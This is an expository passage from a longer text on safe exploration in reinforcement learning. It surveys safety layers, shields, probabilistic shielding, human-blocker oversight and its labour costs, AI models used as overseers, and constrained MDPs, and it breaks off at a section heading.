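Intrinsic fear needs the knowledge in the top row, plus a fear radius and a fear factor. A person who blocks dangerous actions supplies the knowledge in the second row. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that a classifier trained on old records can do a similar job if the agent has only a few actions to choose from. But a steering angle or a motor speed can take infinitely many values, so a program can't check them one by one.

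### Predicting one step ahead

Dalal and colleagues designed a safety layer for such continuous actions. It monitors measured quantities, called safety signals, such as the temperature in a data centre or a robot's distance from a wall. Before training, a neural network learns how sensitive each signal is to the agent's action in each state. The layer then predicts the next value of the signal:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

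Here c(s) is the current signal, a is the action and g(s) is the sensitivity. If the action has several components, g(s) has one entry for each. When the policy proposes an action a₀, the layer looks for the closest action that keeps the predicted signal at or below a limit C. If no more than one limit matters at a time, the answer is

λ = max( 0, [c(s) + g(s) · a₀ − C] / [g(s) · g(s)] )

a = a₀ − λ g(s)

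Suppose the signal is 0.85, the limit is 0.9, the sensitivity is 0.1, and the policy proposes an action of 1. The predicted signal is 0.95, which is 0.05 over the limit. So λ = 0.05/0.1² = 5, and the corrected action is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which brings the predicted signal down to 0.9. If the policy had proposed 0.3, the predicted signal would be 0.88, so λ would be zero and the layer would not change the action.

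The correction brings the signal right up to the limit, so any error in the model can push the signal past it. If the true sensitivity is 0.12, the corrected action gives a signal of 0.91. Designers therefore need to give the method a limit slightly inside the real one.

The margin also has to make up for the layer predicting only one step ahead. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so a layer that first intervenes 5 metres from a wall can't prevent the crash. Dalal and colleagues restrict their method to physical systems where adjusting one or a few actions is enough. Choosing the margin takes some knowledge of how quickly the system responds.

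They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that has to follow a moving target, in one dimension or three. In the other two, it uses thrusters to steer a spaceship to a target, along a corridor or inside a diamond-shaped arena. Crossing a boundary ends the episode.

For comparison, they trained agents without the layer and penalized them for coming within a set margin of a boundary. They tried six margins between 0.08 and 0.23, with ten random seeds for each. Violations did not consistently rise or fall as the margin grew, and the best margin differed from task to task. Even with the best margin, many episodes ended in a violation. With the safety layer, none of the ten agents on any task broke a limit, and those agents also learned faster. On the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target.

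The comparison is somewhat unfair to penalties. Dalal and colleagues varied the margin but used only one penalty size for the ball and one for the spaceship, although the size an agent needs depends on the task. The layer also had the advantage of a model already trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Some of those episodes ended in violations, which the count of zero excludes.

Dalal and colleagues reply that companies often have records of past operation, and that a cautious limit with a backup controller can keep data collection safe. But one of their findings suggests that ordinary records may not be enough. When they collected data by repeating a single random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the layer protected the agent less. Varied actions mattered more than accurate predictions, and the records of a well-run plant probably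 contain few unusual actions.

### A safe policy to fall back on

Some designers already have a controller that is safe but slow or clumsy. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) present a method that starts from such a baseline policy. They assume that the baseline can demonstrate the task safely and help the agent return from unfamiliar states. The baseline can be far from optimal, which makes it much easier to write than a good controller.

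The agent begins by copying the baseline. A simple way to do this is to record the baseline's actions and then, in each new state, take the action from the most similar recorded state. In a helicopter-hovering task, the copy still crashed continually after 100 episodes and 600,000 records, because small errors added up until the helicopter reached states unlike any in the records.

García and Fernández instead let the copy fly and hand control to the baseline whenever the nearest record is further away than a threshold θ. The program records what the baseline does in these situations, which adds records where the copy had none nearby.

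Once the copy is good enough, the agent tries to improve on it by adding random noise to its actions. It learns only from episodes that score about as well as the best so far. If the noise takes it into an unfamiliar state, the baseline takes over until the agent is back in a familiar one. The designer sets the amount of noise, σ, which García and Fernández call the risk parameter. The agent never improves on the baseline without noise, but more noise makes it explore further from what it knows and have more accidents.

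The method treats unfamiliar states as risky and familiar ones as safe. This works if similar states call for similar actions, but two positions a centimetre apart at the top of a stairwell can require very different actions. The baseline might also fail to rescue the agent from states it was never designed to handle. García and Fernández require only that the actions it suggests in those states be safer than random ones.

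*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee. The agent learns a model of the dynamics that estimates its own uncertainty, and a backup controller takes over only when necessary. The designers don't need to know the full dynamics, but they have to supply the backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system will not leave under that controller. They also have to assume that the dynamics are smooth.

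### Shielding, step by step

Engineers sometimes know what the environment can do and can state exactly what they want to avoid. In that case software can work out in advance which actions a shield has to block. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build such shields as follows:

1. The engineers write a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "in the next step". Software converts the rule into an automaton that tracks whether the agent has kept it.
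2. They write a rough model of the environment. The model must include everything the real environment might do, but it needs no probabilities and can omit whatever doesn't affect safety.
3. The software combines the rule and the model into a game. On each turn, the environment can produce any outcome the model allows, and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule.
4. The software finds the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with all the states that obey the rule, and repeatedly removes those from which the agent could be forced out of the set.
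5. While the agent runs, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another state in this set.

The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, while a valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states.

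The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and anything above 99 is too full in the model. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres if the valve were closed for three seconds. Within these limits, the agent learns to save energy on heating. The energy needed depends on the water level in a way the engineers don't know.

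This takes little foreknowledge, since an engineer could read most of the figures off a data sheet. But the figures have to be right, because the proof of safety covers only environments that behave as the model allows. If the pump could actually deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres might add 9 litres and flood the room.

Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded agents never broke their rules and performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned faster. In Seaquest, the rules covered when the submarine had to surface for oxygen and when it was not allowed to. They did not cover collisions, so the submarine could still die that way. The shield also got its information directly from the game simulator, while the agent had to learn from the screen.

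Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach. They argue that a model is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state, because without one nobody could know which actions to allow.

### Shields that learn the probabilities

A shield of this kind would never let the delivery robot cross the landing, whether the robot fell once in twenty crossings or once in a billion. Like the worst-case criterion, it ignores probabilities. A probabilistic shield is more flexible and allows an action if the agent can then keep the chance of an accident over the next h steps below some threshold. With a threshold of 1%, it would block the crossing if the robot fell once in twenty crossings, but not if it fell once in a thousand. However, this shield requires someone to know the probabilities, which recent work tries to learn.

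*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that engineers know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. The agent counts outcomes as it trains, and the program recalculates the shield from these counts every 1,000 episodes. In most of the five simulated environments, this shield led to about as many accidents during training as one computed from the true probabilities.

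Not knowing the probabilities did cost reward, however. In one environment, the agent earns reward by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it:

| Agent | Reward of final policy | Episodes with an accident |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with learned probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Shield with true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The unshielded agent crashed almost every time even though its training included a strong penalty for crashing. The learned shield was about as safe as the one with true probabilities, but its agent earned less than half as much reward.

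A shield that blocks actions because there is too little data can also stop improving, since the agent never collects the data that might show those actions to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent's random exploratory moves, 5% of all steps, bypass the shield, so the shield learns partly from moves it did not protect.

The designer still has to choose how far ahead the shield looks. In another environment, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps, and the riskier road gives more reward. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the riskier road and had an accident in 40% of episodes; when it looked ahead 100 steps or more, the policy took the safe road and had none. As with intrinsic fear's radius, the right setting depends on how long a danger takes to develop.

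Another option is to collect the data before training begins. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses records from earlier runs or a simulator to find a range that very probably contains each true probability. Its shield assumes the worst values in those ranges, tracks how much risk the agent may still take, and can allow a risky action some of the time. Suppose the delivery robot may fall on at most 1% of trips, and the records show that taking the shortcut ends in a fall at most 10% of the time. The shield can let the robot choose the shortcut with probability 0.1. If more data lower the upper limit to 5%, the robot can choose it twice as often.

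With high confidence, this shield keeps the agent safe during both training and operation. But to be 95% confident that the robot falls less than once in a thousand crossings, the engineers need about 3,000 crossings without a fall. They could collect these data in a simulator only if it already simulated the robot's probability of falling correctly.

Mistakes about which outcomes are possible are more serious than imprecise probabilities. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) considers agents that can't observe the full state of the environment. It warns that a shielded agent may still break its rule if the partial model's structure differs from that of the real environment. For example, an engineer who doesn't know about a stairwell will leave falling out of the possible outcomes, and calculating more carefully won't correct the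 omission.

### Always being able to return

The methods that require the most advance knowledge let the agent choose only among policies the designers know to be safe. Nobody could list all such policies by hand. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, instead start from a probability distribution over possible environments and compute which policies leave the agent able to return to where it started.

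Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if, when an operator recalls the agent at a random moment, some return policy would bring it back to its starting state with probability at least δ. A helicopter learning to fly under a δ-safe policy could land safely with probability at least δ if the experiment ended at a random moment.

Some researchers argue that safety is a property of whole policies, not of single states or actions. In one of their examples, two policies start with the same move, but one usually gets the agent home and the other is certain to get it stuck. A shield that forbids a fixed list of moves would have to block both policies or allow both.

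Knowing that a way back exists is also not enough. Suppose the robot can enter a yard with two exits, one leading back to the office and the other to a dead end, and it can't tell which is which. There is certainly a way back, but any plan the robot makes has only an even chance of finding it.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, so it sometimes rules out moves that would have been safe enough.

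They tested it in a simulation of a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could drive into a crater and never get out. Moldovan and Abbeel measured exploration by how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
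| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement explored least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Requiring the rover to keep a way back therefore helped exploration, although the strictest requirement prevented most of the possible gain.

The rover could plan a way back because it started with height maps taken from orbit, accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and could measure nearby slopes before driving on them. Few agents have such good information about the dangers ahead.

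Being able to return doesn't guarantee safety either, since a robot can hurt somebody and still return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compares exploration methods on similar Martian terrain. An agent that checked whether each move was safe, but not whether it could get back, was soon stuck without a safe path to its next target. An agent that checked only whether it could get back didn't avoid any states, because every state was reachable in its model. An agent that checked both explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

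### How an override changes the task

Lipton and colleagues' trade-off assumes that expert methods leave the objective alone. Shields and safety layers do leave the reward function unchanged, but they change what happens when the agent chooses an action. If f(s, a) is the action that the override actually carries out when the agent proposes a, the agent faces new transition probabilities:

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, f(s, a))

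It also receives the reward for f(s, a). Alshiekh and colleagues likewise describe shielding as turning the original MDP into a new one without the unsafe actions.

A shield's effects can spread as far as a penalty's. Suppose a shield keeps the delivery robot off the landing. With only the corridor left, the junction is worth 7.29 instead of 8.55. From the entrance, the route through the junction is worth 0.9⁶ × 7.29 = 3.87, less than the courtyard's 4.30, so the robot crosses the courtyard. The shield has changed the best action eight steps before the possible fall, just as a penalty of 15 did. This is a global change by the definition used for penalties. As with intrinsic fear, the detour is worthwhile if the robot would otherwise fall often, but not if it almost never would.

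If an override never interferes with at least one of the optimal policies, that policy remains optimal. The override can only take actions that the agent could have chosen itself, so no policy can earn more with the override in place than the original optimum, and the policy it leaves alone still earns that amount. Lipton and colleagues' guarantee is strongest under almost the same condition, when some optimal policy never enters a danger state.

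If every optimal policy is unsafe, the designer can at least try to keep the best safe one, which requires a shield that blocks no more than necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields block an action only if it could lead to a violation according to the model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows every policy that is safe in the learned model. Both results depend on the model, so the shield may still block policies that are safe in reality if the model is too conservative.

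The agent also has to be able to learn the best policy the shield allows. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, the usual convergence proofs still apply if the override follows a fixed rule and the agent can observe the shield's internal state. In the tank, the agent has to know how long ago the valve last moved, or the same action will sometimes work and sometimes not, for no reason the agent can see. An adaptive shield breaks the fixed-rule condition whenever it changes. In three of Brorholt and colleagues' environments, the agent's reward dropped after some updates, then recovered as the agent adapted to the new shield.

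Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, asks when an agent under restrictions can still learn the values of the unrestricted task. In a known environment without randomness, it can do so only if the restrictions let it try every action in every state at least some of the time. On a four-by-four grid, a ban on moving right twice in a row meets this condition, because the agent can enter each square by some other move and then move right. A rule that allows moving right only immediately after moving down fails it, because the agent can't enter the top row by moving down and so can never move right from there.

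A permanent block on one action in one state always fails Chen's condition. This failure matters less if no optimal policy uses the action. An agent that learns the unrestricted optimum may still not be allowed to follow it, for example if the best route goes right twice in a row and the restriction forbids that.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) note in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that shields commonly replace an unsafe action with a random safe one or hand over to a fixed controller, without regard to later reward. Their shield uses a model to simulate safe sequences of actions and picks a replacement that is expected to lead to good reward. In grid worlds, looking only a short way ahead was sometimes enough to find the optimal path.

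### Agents that come to rely on the override

An agent that never experiences the consequences of a bad action has little reason to stop proposing it. To find out how much this matters, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*). In the docking tasks, the safety override enforced speed limits, including one that tightened as the spacecraft approached.

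Agents trained with an override stayed safe during training but did not learn to stay safe without it. In one version of the two-dimensional task, they docked successfully 92% of the time with the override on and 34% of the time with it off. In another version, they still docked in 83% of attempts with it off, but they broke a speed limit about 155 times per attempt, compared with about 132 times for agents trained with neither an override nor a penalty.

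Penalizing the agent each time the override intervened made a large difference. In that second version, agents trained with the penalty broke a limit only about once per attempt after the experimenters removed the override. The penalty didn't always work; in the first version, success still fell from 73% to 46%. Not every agent became dependent on the override, and the outcome varied with the random seed.

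Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward function generally matters more than safe exploration. They tested agents without an override to judge what the agents had learned to do on their own, and those trained with only a penalty for violations were consistently among the best. Dalal and colleagues instead counted violations with the layer in place, so their results only seem to contradict this conclusion.

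When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published comparisons, they found that some had started only the safe agents from easier positions or tuned only the safe methods. After they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

A designer who plans to remove the override therefore has a reason to change the reward as well, but doing so can make the agent perform worse. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only one agent found the optimal path. Its shield chose from the agent's three preferred actions and didn't penalize the agent for corrections. The same kind of agent settled on a worse path when it was penalized for them.

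## What it costs to have a human block dangerous actions

A person who watches an agent and stops its worst actions needs very little advance knowledge. The main drawback is the time this takes, which William Saunders, Girish Sastry and colleagues estimated in *Trial without Error*.

Their experiment also directly compared the two sides of Lipton and colleagues' trade-off. Two kinds of agent learned to play Atari games, and both lost reward for actions that a human considered catastrophic. The experimenters blocked those actions for only one kind.

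### Blocking compared with penalties

Saunders and colleagues count an action as catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car that is still learning may drive too slowly, but it may never hit a pedestrian. Their scheme, human intervention reinforcement learning, has three stages:

1. A person watches the agent play a slowed-down game and sees each action before it takes effect. If the action is catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the usual reward. The program records every state and action, and whether the person blocked it.
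2. A neural network called the Blocker learns from these records to predict which actions the person would block. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so the experimenters set it to err on the side of blocking.
3. The Blocker replaces the person, and the game runs at full speed. The Blocker never stops checking actions, so the agent stays protected even if it forgets a danger or explores at random.

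Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so the experimenters picked one outcome to forbid in each of three games. All three outcomes are locally avoidable, which means the agent can still prevent them by changing course at the last moment. In Pong, for example, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, and the agent can always move up just before it gets there. Losing a point is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past, and an overseer would have to be good at Pong to prevent it. With locally avoidable catastrophes, the overseer needs no skill at the game and only has to recognize imminent danger and know one action that averts it. Choosing only locally avoidable outcomes leaves out many real dangers, such as a car that is already going too fast to stop.

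Two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching every frame for about four and a half hours per game. The Blocker then took over for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | With blocking | With penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle near the bottom of the screen | None | Fewer than 100 in 16 million frames, but they never stopped |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None | More than 100,000 in 7 million frames |
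| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 with no oversight | Deaths never stopped |

Blocking didn't seem to slow learning either. The blocked agents improved faster than the penalty-only agents and ended up with much better scores.

In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The Space Invaders result is weaker evidence against penalties, because the learning algorithm there rescaled every reward to 1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe could be no larger than the reward for a successful shot. The penalty prevented most catastrophes in Pong, where an agent with no oversight caused hundreds of thousands, but the catastrophe rate levelled off above zero.

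Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained Pong agent still attempted catastrophic actions while the Blocker was there to stop them. The agent normally chooses its actions at random, with probabilities set by its network, and it attempted 0.012 catastrophic actions per episode. An agent that always took its most probable action attempted more, 0.079 per episode, so the randomness didn't explain the attempts. When the experimenters set the learning rate to zero, so that the network stopped changing, the rates fell to 0.003 with random choices and to zero without them.

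As training continued, the probability of a forbidden move kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3. This points to catastrophic forgetting, the problem that intrinsic fear was designed to solve. Freezing the network therefore helps only if somebody does it when that probability is low. Saunders and colleagues didn't test intrinsic fear, so their results are evidence against ordinary penalties but not against penalties combined with a memory of past accidents. The blocked agents also received penalties, so the comparison measures the effect of adding blocking to a penalty.

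Road Runner was harder because the agent can die in many ways, and some deaths let it score more points. An early Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the agent reached situations that looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The experimenters then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back to label more data whenever the agent's behaviour changes.

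When the catastrophe is simple, one round of human blocking may be enough for many agents. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe for agents with other network designs and for one that used a different learning algorithm. It even worked on an agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### Why a safer agent costs more to oversee

The human's total time C is the time per observation multiplied by the number of observations. The Blocker needs a certain number of catastrophic examples, N. If the agent attempts one catastrophe in every ρ observations, the human has to look at ρ × N observations to see that many, so

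C = t × ρ × N

where t is the average time the human takes over each observation. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

This low figure depended on using an untrained agent, which kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the experimenters had started with an agent that careful, the time would have been

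0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days

That is 110 days of work around the clock, or more than a year of full-time work, to train a network to keep a paddle away from the bottom of a screen.

The overseer needs more time to pass on the same knowledge when the agent is safer, because the Blocker learns from attempted catastrophes and a safer agent attempts fewer of them. An agent that is ten times safer takes ten times as long to oversee. The designers may still need a Blocker, since even the careful Pong agent would attempt about ten catastrophes in a million frames, and it might do worse in a slightly different game.

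Self-driving cars show how much human time this can take. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* gives a rate of about 0.00002 disengagements (switches from automatic to manual control) per mile, or one every 50,000 miles, based on California's report for 2021. Collecting 120 of them would take 6 million miles, which is 200,000 hours behind the wheel at 30 miles per hour. A large company can spread those hours over a fleet, but 120 examples were enough only for the simplest of the Atari catastrophes.

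Catastrophes can also be rare because the agent takes a long time to reach them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to visit all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing the agent would take a person at least a year.

The scheme's own penalties add to the problem. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. After the human blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. It then rarely went under the other two barriers, so the overseer would have needed an estimated 70 hours to collect examples there. The experimenters avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

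Lipton and colleagues' objection that expert methods presume too much foreknowledge doesn't quite fit this method, because the overseers didn't have to predict anything before training began. But they did have to be present when each example occurred, which can be just as impractical.

### Getting by with fewer labels

Saunders and colleagues mostly propose reducing ρ or N, since a person can hardly judge an observation in less than 0.1 seconds. For example, they suggest having the agent seek out catastrophes early, while the human is watching. They warn that making the agent learn faster may increase the human labor needed, because the agent also learns sooner to avoid the examples the Blocker needs.

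In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to simulated pucks, a robot arm and four-legged robots that had to avoid obstacles. During the oversight phase, they withheld the penalty for collisions so that the agent wouldn't learn to avoid obstacles, and they started some episodes next to one. The labeller only had to judge whether the agent was touching an obstacle, which took about 0.1 seconds. Labelling took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for the four-legged robots. Starting a real robot beside an obstacle would also save time, but the overseer would have to prevent more collisions.

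People can also try to cause failures instead of waiting for them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone is injured. At its strict final setting, it missed only two injuries in a test set of about 100,000 ordinary snippets, so a person would have to read around 50,000 such snippets to find one failure. Contractors who deliberately tried to fool the first version of the classifier needed 20 minutes per failure on average, or 13 with a tool that suggested wording changes. After the classifier had trained on their examples, they needed 44 minutes, or 26 with the tool. Deliberate search finds failures much faster than waiting does, but each new failure still takes longer to find as the classifier improves.

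Another proposal is to have the agent plan with a learned model of its environment. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) had a human oversee such an agent, which gave the Blocker a better mix of examples. In a grid world where the agent had to keep out of water, a Blocker trained on 1,000 of this agent's steps agreed with the human 89% of the time, compared with 78% for one trained on an ordinary agent's steps. It caught every dangerous action in a held-out test, but the agent still entered the water 22 times during training, so a perfect score on held-out examples did not guarantee safety. The ordinary agent with its own Blocker entered the water 157 times.

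A model can also extend blocking to catastrophes that are not locally avoidable. One of Xu and colleagues' pucks needs about 13 steps to stop from full speed, so a Blocker that checks only the next move intervenes too late. Their program simulates several steps ahead and overrides the agent if the Blocker flags danger at any of them. This method almost eliminated catastrophes in the puck tasks and reduced them in the others, while a version of Saunders and colleagues' scheme worked only for the puck that could stop at once. As with the fear radius, the designer must choose how many steps to simulate.

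The labelling work drops much further if somebody can judge events after they happen. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, consider irreversible states, from which an agent can't recover by itself, such as when a robot arm has knocked a mug out of reach. Once an episode enters such a state, every later state is also irreversible. The labeller can therefore start by judging whether the agent could still recover at the middle of the episode, and each answer halves the number of states left to check. Labelling a 500-step episode takes about nine answers. In a maze task, 3,260 answers were enough to label all 200,000 states.

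Xie and colleagues' method reverses the relation between safety and human labour. As the agent learns to avoid irreversible states, its runs become longer and fewer, so the labeller has less to do. A careful agent takes a lot of labour to oversee when a human must catch each catastrophe before it happens. The method avoids this by letting the agent enter the bad states, which is acceptable if the result is a dropped mug but not if it is an injured person.

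Saunders and colleagues also suggest letting the human take breaks while the agent is far from danger. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), an expert supervises the first two drives of a simulated car. A network learns to give high scores to actions that differ from the expert's, and afterwards the car calls the expert only when the score is high. With 2,000 steps of expert attention, the car succeeded on 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for an earlier method that calls for help in unfamiliar situations. The expert succeeded on 84%.

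However, that expert was a trained neural network, and Cai and colleagues ran no tests with people. A person who gets a sudden call has to look up and understand the traffic before they can help. The method also sets its threshold so that roughly the top 5% of scores trigger a call, with no guarantee about the other 95%. Saunders and colleagues set a much stricter standard, under which a program that decides when to ask must never let a new kind of catastrophe through unsupervised.

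Other ways of reducing the number of labels can also perform well on average without preventing rare disasters. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) presents a method for choosing which experiences to label. On one maze task, it reached 90% of the return possible with full feedback using about 30 times fewer labels, but an agent can get 90% of the possible return and still cause an occasional catastrophe. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), which addresses rare events more directly, argues that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient and that including dangerous near misses, which are more common, makes the estimates more reliable.

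### AI models as overseers

The careful Pong agent would have produced 12 million observations to label, far too many for one person. Many copies of an AI model could share the work, but this solves the problem only if the model recognises danger reliably enough.

In some tasks, a language model can write a rule that replaces human labels. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) gives a language model a written description of what counts as unsafe, and the model writes a program that labels each observation. The prompt includes an instruction to be conservative and count some near violations as unsafe too. A person then writes one description instead of thousands of labels, but they have to know the danger well enough to describe it in advance, which requires some of the foreknowledge that live oversight avoids.

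Models that take images as input need less description, but it can be hard to tell what they are responding to. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, to guide simulated cars. The share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the densest traffic but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest setting. Some of the improvement may have come from cars that hardly moved. In a separate racing task, Tetteh and Fleming found no sign that CLIP predicted collisions.

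Their follow-up, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026), examined a CLIP safety score that fell about twenty steps before a racing car hit something. The drop was larger when obstacles were far away than when they were near, and negating the "safe" captions hardly changed it. The score seems mostly to measure whether the picture still looks like a racing car on a track, which can change before a crash for reasons unrelated to the obstacle. CLIP dates from 2021 and is much weaker than current models, but for any AI overseer, a fall in accidents doesn't prove that it can detect danger.

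Larger models do better at judging described situations. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), two since-replaced models agreed with human judgements about injuries roughly 90% of the time. That would not be accurate enough for a Blocker. A labeller that was wrong on one observation in ten, whether dangerous or safe, would miss 12 of the 120 catastrophic observations among the 20,000 from Pong and raise nearly 2,000 false alarms. An overseer also has to act in time, so *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) tests whether models can identify the last moment in a video at which a robot could have prevented an injury.

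By late 2026, researchers had begun to let AI models take over from robots directly. In *EqC* (2026), an alarm detects when a robot folding clothes is in trouble, and an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes control and demonstrates a recovery. This automates both the decision to intervene and the expert's work, but only as a proof of concept, and the agent first had to practise on the physical robot. Having a model review a robot's actions also takes resources, so *FastHarness* (2026) uses past outcomes to decide how often it should do so, much as Saunders and colleagues wanted to ration the human's time.

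People still have to check the AI overseer. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that humans may take control less often but do more oversight work in total, because labels, audits and approvals also take time. Showing that an overseer misses fewer than one catastrophe in a thousand takes about 3,000 catastrophic cases without a miss, by the same arithmetic as for the delivery robot's falls. If those cases had to come from the careful Pong agent, a person would need more than seven years to find them at 0.8 seconds per observation. Staged or simulated cases would take far less time to collect, but they would have to resemble the catastrophes the agent will attempt.

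## Constraints in place of penalties

To set a penalty, a designer has to decide how much reward to subtract for an accident. With a constraint, the designer sets a limit on acceptable harm and leaves the reward unchanged. This seems to avoid Lipton and colleagues' dilemma, because nobody has to change the reward or know in advance which policies are safe.

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds two things to an ordinary MDP: a cost c(s, a) for each action in each state, and a limit d. If V(π) is the expected return of policy π and C(π) is its expected total cost, the agent's task is to

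maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A task can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 for the delivery robot, everything else has a cost of 0, and the owner accepts a fall on 1% of trips from the junction. With costs discounted like rewards, the limit is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The shortcut has an expected cost of 0.045, five times the limit, so the robot can't always take it. Its best policy is to take the shortcut with probability 0.2 and the corridor otherwise, which meets the limit exactly and gives an expected return of 0.2 × 8.55 + 0.8 × 7.29 = 7.54.

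### How a limit becomes a penalty

Most algorithms for CMDPs work with the Lagrangian, which combines the return and the constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ [ C(π) − d ]

The number λ, called the multiplier, is never negative. For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L is the one that does best under the reward r − λc. The multiplier is therefore a penalty weight. Unlike an ordinary penalty, it changes during training:

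λ ← max( 0, λ + η [ C(π) − d ] )

It rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is under it. The step size η sets how fast.

Suppose η is 100, and the robot finds the best policy for the current penalty before each update. It starts with λ = 0 and takes the shortcut, so λ rises by 100 × (0.045 − 0.009) = 3.6 per update. After eight updates λ is 28.8, and the robot switches to the corridor. There λ falls by 0.9 per update, so after one update it is 27.9 and the robot returns to the shortcut. That raises λ to 31.5, and the robot stays in the corridor for the next four updates. From then on, it spends one period in five on the shortcut, so its average cost equals the limit.

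The program found the critical penalty of 28 without anyone specifying how often the robot falls or what a delivery is worth. But the robot fell on one trip in twenty during its first eight periods.

This method changes the reward, since the robot maximises r − λc throughout training. The limit can also change the robot's choices well before the danger, as a penalty or a shield would. If the same 1% limit applies to trips from the entrance, the best policy takes the shortcut on one trip in five and crosses the courtyard on the rest, a choice the robot makes eight steps before it could fall.

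One clear advantage of a constraint is that it should have no effect when the agent doesn't need it. If the robot falls only once in a thousand crossings, the shortcut already meets the 1% limit, so the multiplier stays at zero and the best policy is still the original one. In the same situation, intrinsic fear with a fear factor of 2 sent the robot across the courtyard.

### Two algorithms

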